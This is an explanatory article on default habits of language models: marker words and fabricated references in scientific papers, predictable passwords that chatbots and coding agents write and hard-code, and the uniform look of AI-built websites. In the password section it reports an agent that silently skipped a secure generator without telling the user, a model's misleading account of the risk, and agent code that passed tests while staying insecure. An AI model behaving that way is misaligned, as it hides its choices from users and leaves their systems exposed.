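The lower figures are also the least certain. In the mostly native English-speaking countries, about 96% of papers in 2025 contained at least one of the marker words used for this comparison. An estimate of 37% implies that the trend had predicted just under 94%. If the trend had predicted 95%, the estimate would have been only 20%. An error of the same proportion would lower the December estimate only from 89% to about 86%. The December estimate also agrees reasonably well with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they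 used a model for help with writing.

Marker words have spread beyond English and beyond science, but less evenly. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared a model's continuations of news articles with human text. In 24 of the languages, the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasise". Words the model favoured became more common in news writing in 26 languages, but in Korean and five others they became less common relative to ordinary words, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out. In English news, the frequency of "emphasize" rose by 43% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, a modest change compared with that of "delves" in medical abstracts.

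Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) estimates that 10% of English-language web pages show significant signs of AI authorship. The researchers ran a detection program on 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over one-third. The program also mistakenly flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but that error is small compared with the roughly 9% it flagged in January 2026. It flagged only about 1% of university and government pages that month. Words such as "delve", "interplay" and "testament" were more than twice as frequent across the web as three years earlier.

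### What marker words show about review

A marker word is evidence that a model worked on a text, but it doesn't show whether the author read the result. Some authors ask a model to correct their grammar and then check every sentence, while others paste in a whole paragraph without reading it, and the word "underscore" may appear in either case. In a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Use has grown since then, but most marker words may still come from editing. References to papers that don't exist are much better evidence that nobody checked the text.

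Even careful review can leave default wording in place. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 793 NLP papers. The latest versions used "rather than" slightly more often, although its use rose in about as many papers as it fell. The papers' authors, who may have revised with a model's help, may have seen no reason to remove the phrase. Two experienced researchers judged a sample of sentences without knowing where each came from. They found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and seldom agreed on which ones.

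The phrase "rather than" was seven times as frequent in the 2026 papers as in papers from 2019, and the average 2026 paper used it about eight times. If about one use in ten annoys a reader, roughly half of the 2026 papers will contain at least one annoying use. An author who checks each sentence separately would find little wrong with most of them, because the problem comes from repetition.

A marker word can also appear in text that no model helped write. People adopt words they often read or hear, and there are signs that they have done so with ChatGPT's vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and similar words abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared the rise with an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT,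 and attributed the difference to the chatbot. Some speakers could have been reading scripts that a model had helped write, but a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech found the same trend, which suggests that people had started to use the words themselves.

The estimates for scientific papers would be too high if people had adopted the excess words in their own writing, and too low if they were avoiding them. Some authors now remove "delve" because it is so notorious, and a few of the early marker words have declined in papers while others have continued to rise. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether adoption or avoidance has the stronger effect. They expect both effects to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing, but this is a judgement that becomes less secure the further their trend extends beyond 2022. Adoption is unlikely to account for most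 of an increase this large in three years, but it does mean that we can't conclude anything about a particular paper from a single "delve".

Avoidance also complicates the comparison between countries. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native and non-native speakers might use models equally often, but native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. Some of the gap between 37% and 72% could therefore reflect editing skill, though surveys show that many researchers use models to translate their drafts.

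Researchers who are not native English speakers benefit considerably. Much of science is published in English, and reviewers and readers may find a good study harder to follow if its English is awkward. A model can correct the language in minutes, without the cost of a professional editor. In 2022, 92% of papers from mostly native English-speaking countries contained at least one marker word from the set used to compare countries, against 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Many of these words are advanced English vocabulary, so their spread has made papers sound more alike and also removed a visible difference between native and non-native authors.

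A journal that treats marker words as a sign of carelessness risks penalising people who used a model to improve their English, and overlooking fluent authors who deleted the words but checked nothing else.

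## Unread text and false references in published papers

Some published papers contain model output that hardly anyone would have kept after reading it. In 2024, an article on lithium batteries began its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". By contrast, an author who used a model to correct grammar might read the word "underscore" and reasonably keep it. Other papers cite studies that don't exist, which readers can discover only by looking them up.

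### Chatbot phrases in journal articles

The battery article is in Academ-AI, a public collection of papers that appear to contain undeclared chatbot text. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed the first 500 examples. Glynn found most of them by searching Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, then read each result in context because some papers have good reason to contain such phrases. According to PopSci's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*, some of the examples shared online came from research about AI models.

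| Sign of chatbot text | Share of the 500 papers |
|---|---|
| "I" or "my", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of a last update or the end of the training data | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or similar | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult more recent or authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| Addressing the user as "you" | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT | 11.6% |
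| Statement that the writer is a language model | 8.6% |

"As an AI language model" is the best-known of these phrases but one of the rarest, though the shares partly depend on which phrases Glynn searched for. All of the phrases except the button label are default patterns that suit a conversation, where it is useful to warn the user that the model's information may be out of date.

The 449 journal articles came from 345 journals, many of them obscure, and the other 51 documents were conference papers. Major academic publishers published 13% of the articles but 88% of the conference papers, most of which came from the engineering association IEEE. Glynn collected examples rather than sampling papers at random, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

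Glynn also found that the journals in the collection had higher citation scores than other journals in a large index, and concluded that influential journals were making these mistakes despite their resources. But one article with such a mistake is enough to put a journal in the collection. The typical indexed journal in the collection published 363 papers in 2023, compared with 42 for the others, so it had far more opportunities to make a mistake.

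By November 2024, publishers had acted on only 15 of the 500 papers. They retracted six, formally corrected five and changed five without a notice. One paper is in both of the last two groups. Four of the five formal corrections still did not meet the publisher's rules on declaring AI use, and two of those four left the chatbot's text in place.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

There is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025). A Russian chemist noticed it in a paper in 2022 and reported it on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published work (Retraction Watch, 2025).

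The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice, independently. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two articles in double columns. When someone later digitised them, the software read across the gap and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested this origin after finding one of the articles.

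The second origin is probably a mistranslation. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. Both papers predate GPT-3, the first model known to reproduce the phrase, which OpenAI released in 2020. The publisher MDPI later changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in another paper, which also supports this explanation.

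Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the 1950s articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded from developers' disclosures about their training data that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

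This is good evidence that the models learned the faulty scan. It is less certain that they learned it from Common Crawl, because outsiders can't search GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so a difference in data may not be the whole explanation.

Models may then put the phrase into papers, but this remains a conjecture. They are most likely to produce it when prompted with a snippet of the original article, and Snoswell and colleagues don't report whether a model uses it when someone asks for help with an ordinary description of microscope work. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits a repeated mistranslation, or copying within a group, better than an error in models that people use worldwide.

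Springer Nature retracted the paper in which the chemist had found the phrase, citing compromised peer review among other problems. Elsevier at first defended another paper containing the phrase, which was about cellulose made by bacteria. The journal's editor-in-chief had examined the nonsensical phrase and accepted it, explaining that it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

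### Why a model invents a reference

A model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely token after another. Glynn, following the US standards agency NIST, attributes invented information to training on next-token prediction, which rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true.

References are easy to imitate because they all have nearly the same form. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so once the model has written the first author's name, the correct title is by far the most likely continuation. For a narrow topic, no single title may stand out, but certain surnames, technical terms and journals are still likely, and the model combines them into a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The model could instead write that it has no suitable paper to cite, but training text seldom contains such a statement where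 a reference belongs. Preference training may not correct this if the raters don't look up the references.

The default is therefore to supply something in the form of a reference, while the details vary with the topic. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises experiments that fit this explanation. In one, the invented references always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. In another, researchers removed citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked three models to fill the gaps. Between 64% and 68% of the suggested papers existed, and the median citation count of these was 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. Favouring highly cited papers is also a default pattern, and checking that a paper exists would not reveal it.

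Newer models still produce false references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that invent a paper from those that decline to answer or give wrong details for a real one. Only tests of the models themselves can measure these differences, because a published reference list doesn't show which model, if any, produced it.

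### How many references don't exist

The largest search for individual false references is an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers took each of the 97.1 million references with an identifying number, retrieved the record for that number, and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, they searched for the title in four databases, and they classified the reference as fabricated only if they found the title in none of them.

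The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The automatic system had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably not fabricated. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a paper on urinary surgery had 18 out of 30.

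In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were invented, without trying to identify individual fabrications. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or missing database entries, so the researchers measured the failure rate for the period before ChatGPT and attributed any later excess to invented references. Kobak and colleagues had used much the same method with excess words.

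| Archive | Main subjects | Papers examined | Estimated share of references that don't exist, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 0.27% |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

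The two teams' results for PubMed Central differ widely. Papers in the Zhao team's sample had just over 50 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. Much of the gap is probably because the Topaz team left out references without identifying numbers, which many invented references may lack. The Topaz figure is therefore closer to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it depends on the old failure rate staying constant. If authors began to cite more sources that the databases don't cover, the estimate would be too high. Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

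False references have increased similarly in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three language-technology conferences. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

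Counts of invented references may be too high if they rely only on automatic matching. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 71 of them genuine. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the genuine references.

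### Who could have noticed

The battery article had five authors. A medical case report had eight, and one of its sentences about an injury broke off into "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information". Each paper also passed an editor and, under normal peer review, at least one referee, a researcher who assesses the paper for the journal.

These numbers count everyone who could have noticed the text, whether or not they read it. Co-authors sometimes read only their own part. Text can also enter a paper late. In a correction to an article in the journal *Toxins*, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit "newly added content" and overlooked the button label in their haste. If they added this content after the referees' reports, the referees may never have seen it. A leftover phrase shows that nobody read the final version carefully enough to stop it, but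 the research may still have been reviewed.

False references are much harder to notice. The ones that Topaz and colleagues found suited the paper's topic, had the correct format and often named real researchers. A referee could read every line carefully and still miss them. In a *PLOS ONE* article with six authors, 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist, and the journal discovered this only because someone had also pasted the button label "regenerate response" into the reference list.

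*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) studied 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper, and the citations still got through. Badalova and Mayr report that a final check for the 2026 ACL conference found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. Peer review doesn't normally include checking each reference, which is a different task from judging an argument. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

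Published papers don't show how many false references reviewers removed, but Zhao and colleagues examined how many remained after two kinds of checks. On arXiv, where moderators screen papers but don't systematically check references, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their later journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after review by referees and editors and the authors' own revisions.

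Papers with more authors had lower rates of invented references. Larger teams may catch more errors because more people read the draft, but small teams may also use models more often or have less experience. Experience probably accounts for some of the difference, since researchers whose papers contained invented references had published far less before 2023 than those who wrote comparable papers.

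### Papermills and older errors

Besides neglect, another possible cause is papermills, businesses that sell finished papers or places in the list of authors. Someone who buys a finished paper may never have intended to check it. The retracted paper with "vegetative electron microscopy" matched an advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram. In the Topaz audit, 11 papers in one surgical journal had the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

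Papermills existed before ChatGPT. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports that over 10% of the 2022 cancer papers in the most-cited journals had titles and abstracts resembling those of retracted papermill papers. This suggests, but does not prove, that a large industry was ready to adopt chatbots as soon as they appeared. Some of the increase in false references may therefore reflect more papermill activity. Topaz and colleagues mention changes in which journals the archive includes as another possible factor.

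Ordinary human error is a less likely explanation for the increase. People have always got years, page numbers and spellings wrong, but those references usually still lead to a real paper. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes that humans rarely invent whole references, because its authors know of no reported cases. That is weak evidence on its own, since few people looked for such cases before chatbots. The failure rate that the Zhao team measured is stronger evidence, because it was stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four archives. On arXiv, fields with more signs of model-written text also tended to have more invented references (correlation 0.44).

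Models are therefore probably the main cause of the increase, although nobody can tell from a reference alone whether a model produced it. Most authors who use models still seem to avoid at least the most visible form of the problem. By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers showed signs of model use, but Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in fewer than one in 200.

### How errors return to training data

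OpenAI could search its own training data for goblins, but no company controls the public web. A bad scan of a 1950s journal could remain there unnoticed until developers collected it for training, and false references may be entering training data the same way. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that are listed only because other papers cite them. A researcher who searches for such a title finds an entry and may take it as confirmation that the work exists. Some of the fabricated references in the Topaz audit have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform medical care, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

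Copying also makes the errors harder to measure. When Zhao and colleagues couldn't match a title, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented reference would therefore pass their test if enough authors copied it.

Developers often train models on the same open archives, so Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's invented references. They did not test this, and it would be hard to prove. A model that reproduces a false reference may have memorised it from a published paper, or it may have invented the same plausible title. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is easier to trace because it is so unlikely to arise by chance.

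Removing the errors from training data is also difficult. A developer could delete every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy", but would also lose the articles that explain the mistake. False references share no phrase to search for, so someone would have to look up each one. Publishers could correct the papers before developers collect them, but at the time of the Topaz audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

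## Passwords that repeat

Someone who gets a password from a chatbot can't tell whether the chatbot has already given it to other people. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, researchers at the security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. They received only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came back 18 times.

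### What the models returned

Most of the other passwords were very similar. In Irregular's list, 26 of the 50 begin with a capital G, and all 26 continue with the same seven characters. No password repeats a character, although a truly random 16-character password drawn from 70 possible characters would do so about 84% of the time. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to be random. West and Potts found the same tendency when they asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. The base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random ones do, but those from the versions with further training most often contained none.

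GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords per answer, so Irregular compared the first one from each. Of these, 44 began with a lowercase v, and 21 contained the string `vQ7!mZ`. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password exactly, but 41 of its 50 began with K or k, and two differed only in one character near the end. Gemini 3 Pro warned users not to rely on its password, on the grounds that it had passed through servers. Irregular considers this a misleading account of the risk.

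Older models made mistakes that were easier to see. When the security company Kaspersky tested 1,000 model-written passwords in 2025, 26% of ChatGPT's, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's lacked a digit or a special character. SecurityBrief UK reported that 33% of ChatGPT's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 88% of DeepSeek's failed Kaspersky's own strength test. A user might have noticed a missing digit, but the passwords in Irregular's lists mix letters, digits and symbols, so the remaining fault is harder to see.

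### Why predicting text works against random choice

A secure password generator gives every allowed character the same chance at every position, whatever came before. With 70 characters, each has about a 1.4% chance. The generator gets its randomness from the operating system, which collects it from unpredictable hardware events. A language model also draws its tokens at random, but training has made some tokens much more likely than others at each step. After `G7$`, Claude wrote "k" in all 26 cases.

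Irregular concludes that language models are designed to do the opposite of what a password requires. The models people use do conflict with that requirement, but prediction alone doesn't cause the conflict. The best prediction for the next character of a truly random string gives every character an equal chance, so a model that had fully learned this would write good passwords.

Base models come closer to choosing evenly at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that two versions of Olmo 3 gave to each of the ten digits when asked for a random one. The base model gave no digit more than 14%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to 3.

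In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tracked how OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, became worse at random sampling during training. They asked for draws from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured how much of the probability was in the wrong place. The average rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Extra pretraining, mostly on code, did not cause a similar increase in another model, Qwen2.5. The base models were also unreliable, so later training seems to have made an existing weakness much worse.

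Finished models can describe a random distribution more accurately than they can sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities in a single answer, it was off by only 3% on average, but the error was 52% when they asked for one draw at a time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models on 15 distributions, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution when each request was separate, according to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026).

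### How 98 bits become 27

Security specialists usually measure a password's strength by its entropy, in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely passwords, so 20 bits correspond to about a million passwords and 100 bits to about 10³⁰. A character chosen uniformly from a set of 70 has log₂(70) ≈ 6.13 bits of entropy, so a password of 16 characters chosen independently in this way has about 98 bits.

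Strength meters gave Claude's password much the same rating. KeePass, a widely used password manager, put it at around 100 bits, and another program, zxcvbn, estimated that cracking it would take centuries. These programs check one string at a time for dictionary words, familiar formats and common characters. If they find none, they treat the string as random. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* describes this as surface complexity that hides predictability. A meter could recognise these passwords only if its dictionary included them, as it already includes the most common passwords.

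Irregular estimated the real entropy by counting how often each character appeared at each position. Shannon's formula multiplies each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. For the first character, it gives:

| First character | Times in 50 passwords | Probability | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| k | 9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| g | 7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| K, T, j and x | 2 each | 0.04 each | 0.74 together |
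| Total | 50 | 1 | 2.08 |

The first character therefore has 2.08 bits instead of 6.13. Adding up all the positions gives about 27 bits for the whole password instead of 98. Websites normally store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. Irregular estimates that an attacker with a copy of the hash could recover a 27-bit password in seconds, compared with billions of years for a 98-bit one. The estimate assumes a simple hashing method and unlimited guesses.

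Even 27 bits is probably too high, because adding up the entropy at each position treats the positions as independent. In this list, every password that begins with G continues with the same seven characters. If the positions were independent, the most common password would be expected less than 1% of the time, but it appeared 36% of the time. Applying Shannon's formula to whole passwords gives only 4.0 bits. This is certainly too low for a password generator with many rare outputs, since the formula can't give more than log₂(50) = 5.6 bits for 50 samples. The true value probably lies between 4 and 27 bits, and this sample is too small to narrow that range.

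The most likely password matters more to an attacker than this average. An attacker who knew which password Claude produces most often, and knew that Claude had written the target's password under the same conditions, would guess it on the first attempt 36% of the time. That is a strength of log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. Locking the account after five wrong passwords would therefore give little protection.

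Irregular could read some of GPT-5.2's probabilities directly, because OpenAI's programming interface returns the five most likely tokens at each step. The entropy of one 20-character password, added up over all the steps, was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 bits for a password chosen at random. The fifteenth character had a 99.7% chance of being a 2.

Each probability already takes the preceding characters into account, so this method avoids the problem of independence. But it relies on a single password, and Irregular counted everything outside the top five as one option, which makes the total too low. At the first character, those other options shared 18.7% of the probability. Spreading that evenly over 65 characters would raise the estimate for it from 2.2 bits to 3.3.

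### A small sample and an unnoticed setting

The percentages for Claude are also uncertain, since a password that appears 18 times in 50 attempts could have a true share of about 24% to 50%. NDTV described another set of 50 Claude passwords from Irregular, which contained only 23 different passwords. The most common one appeared ten times and was different from the most common one in the first set. The most common password therefore seems to depend on the model version or the settings, but both sets show heavy repetition.

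Irregular ran its main tests at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts had chosen this value by default, and the researchers admit that they didn't notice at first. The most common password appeared in all ten attempts at a temperature of 0, and in two of ten at 1.0, the highest that Claude allows. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much less repetition there is at 1.0 than at 0.7, but the nine different passwords generated at 1.0 were hardly random, since they all followed the same pattern.

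### How model-written passwords get into software

Coding agents could avoid the problem by running a short command that produces a secure password, but Irregular found that they don't always do so. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini CLI usually used a secure generator when asked "Please generate a password", but the model wrote the password itself when the request was "Please suggest a password".

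Claude Code with the older Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password without a generator. In one run, it reasoned that the request was too simple to need tools, but didn't tell the user this. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex planned to check with the user, then asked only about length and character types. Irregular gives no counts for these tests, so they show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

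When a developer asks an agent to set up a database without mentioning a password, the agent supplies the one the database needs, along with every other detail the request left open. Some agents often generated the password properly when Irregular asked for a "secure" server running MariaDB, a popular database program, but the agents sometimes wrote the password themselves when it left out "secure" and then asked for an administrator account. A developer who is vibe coding, or building software by instructing a model and reading little or none of the code, might not know that the password exists.

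A hard-coded credential is a password or key written directly into code or a settings file. It is a security fault even if it is perfectly random, because anyone who can read the file can use it, and every copy of the software contains the same one. One script that an agent wrote for a PostgreSQL database uses the password `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024` if the person running it hasn't set another. A settings file for a Redis database included a comment with instructions to replace the password before using it in production, but the database runs even if nobody replaces it.

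Functional tests don't catch such faults. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which coding agents' work passed its checks but was insecure, and hard-coded secrets accounted for ten of them.

The habit is older than the current agents. In August 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for code to set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud (*Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*). Both put an administrator password in the code, but only Claude added a reminder to change it. When asked for random passwords, ChatGPT wrote a list without running any code. Claude first gave a correct answer, but wrote passwords itself when the question was phrased slightly differently.

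In a survey by the recruitment site hh.ru and Kaspersky, 7% of workers in the Stavropol region and the wider North Caucasus used AI to create passwords for work accounts, according to Российская газета's *Семь процентов ставропольцев использовали ИИ для создания корпоративных паролей* (2026). Agents are also starting to open accounts for their users, which is why the security writer Bruce Schneier considered Irregular's results worth attention, though unsurprising, in Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026). Irregular watched ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, write its own password when it registered on a discussion site.

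### How many are in use

Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of results. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords, then searched more systematically. It collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and recorded how often each character followed another. These frequencies form a Markov chain, which a program can use to estimate how likely each model is to write a given password. The program identified the right model for 55% of a second set of model-written passwords, and the right company for 65%.

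GitGuardian ran the program on 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed 28,000 of them, about one in 1,200, as model-written. About 1,800 settings files contained at least one. GitGuardian concluded that the problem "is not widespread". Its article ends by promoting its own scanner, but a more alarming conclusion would have served that commercial interest better, which makes this one more credible.

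The count could be too low or too high. The program probably missed some model-written passwords, because GitGuardian set strict thresholds and excluded xAI's models, whose passwords look too much like those people invent. But GitGuardian doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and a rate of 0.08% would be enough to produce all 28,000 results even if models wrote none of the passwords. Running the program on passwords from before ChatGPT would show how many false alarms to expect, much as older abstracts provided a baseline for marker words.

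GitGuardian found that Claude was named as a co-author in 41 of 8,700 saved code changes containing a password that the program attributed to Anthropic's models. This suggests that agents do hard-code passwords. It would also support the program's accuracy if GitGuardian had shown that Claude was named less often in other code changes.

GitGuardian's Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter, whereas 30 of Irregular's 50 began with a capital. The string `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GitGuardian's GPT-5.2 passwords and 42% of Irregular's. Different prompts or settings could explain these differences, but GitGuardian doesn't describe its own. Both companies found that Claude Opus 4.6 often repeats passwords. In GitGuardian's test, only 35% of its 200 passwords were unique.

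GitGuardian found no repeated passwords from the GPT-5 family, but one password appears twice in Irregular's list for GPT-5.2. Passwords can be weak even when none repeat. If a model chose evenly among a million passwords, 200 attempts would all give different results about 98% of the time, but each password would have only about 20 bits of entropy.

The number of passwords on GitHub is also a poor measure of the harm that predictability causes, because a password in public code is exposed however random it is. A survey cited by *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 28.65 million newly leaked passwords, keys and other secrets on public GitHub in 2025. A predictable password adds danger mainly where outsiders can't read the code, such as on a company's own server, and GitGuardian couldn't look there.

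### What a prompt can and cannot fix

Irregular calls the weakness of these passwords "unfixable by prompting". Other experiments support this for passwords that the model writes itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. They also tried seven other ways of asking for draws from the simple distributions in their study, including step-by-step reasoning, and the average error never fell below 43%.

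However, the difference between "suggest" and "generate" shows that a prompt can make an agent use a secure generator. This works because the randomness then comes from another program. Opus 4.6 also used a generator more readily than Opus 4.5 for the same request, so developers can apparently train this habit into a model.

Running code doesn't guarantee a random result. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run a short program to pick a number. The programs were sensible, but the results repeated, probably because the system that ran them always started the random number generator from the same seed, the number that determines everything it produces. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. The time would be a poor seed for a password, because an attacker may be able to guess roughly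 when the agent created the password. Irregular recommends tools such as `openssl rand`, which don't depend on the model to supply a seed.

Neither company names a model released after February 2026, and the closest evidence on later models concerns random choice in general. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models 1,024 times to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same server about 70% of the time. An attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded 99.9% of the time against this model and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75% if the choice had been random. So newer models still seem unable to write a random password unaided, but this experiment doesn't show how often newer agents would call a generator instead.

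Irregular advises people to use a password manager, and companies to replace any password that a model may have written. It suggests that developers add an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, but rely mainly on technical controls that block or override model-written passwords. Secret scanning, an automatic check, can find a password in a file before the developer publishes it.

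Even a random password is less safe if an agent displays it. GitGuardian points out that a password from a chatbot or agent has travelled over the network to the model's provider and may remain in a log, which is similar to the warning in Gemini 3 Pro's output. To avoid this, the agent can write an installation script that generates the password on the machine that needs it and stores it where the agent doesn't read it.

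Someone still has to check the code when a language model writes a password generator. When Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for one, both used Python's `random` module, which is meant for tasks such as simulations, instead of `secrets`, which is meant for passwords. On most computers, Python seeds `random` with randomness from the operating system, so Trail of Bits overstated the danger when it warned that the current time determines the output and an attacker could therefore list every password the script might have produced. But an attacker who sees enough output from `random` can still predict what comes next, and the passwords look equally random with either module.

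## The common look of AI-generated websites

People who ask a language model for a web page often describe its purpose but not its appearance, and the results tend to look alike. According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (November 2025), a model without design guidance will almost always give a landing page the plain typeface Inter, purple gradients on a white background and very little animation. Another common feature is a row of identical boxes, or cards, each with an icon on top. Anyone can see these defaults before publishing the page, unlike the flaws in a weak password that looks random.

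### Where the purple may come from

The most popular explanation begins with Tailwind, a set of ready-made styles for web pages. Developers apply a style by writing its name in the code. For example, `bg-indigo-500` gives a button a medium indigo background. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, used that style for every button in Tailwind UI, a commercial collection of website components. In August 2025, he apologised for having done this five years earlier because, he said, every AI-generated interface was now indigo too. Zuo points out in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics* that the apology was a joke.

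According to GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend*, tutorials and open-source projects copied the indigo buttons, their code ended up in training data, and models learned that buttons are usually indigo. *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same* presents this explanation as settled fact. It is plausible, because models do learn which pieces of code usually appear together, but it is unconfirmed. OpenAI searched its own rewards and training data for goblins, but nobody appears to have done the same for indigo.

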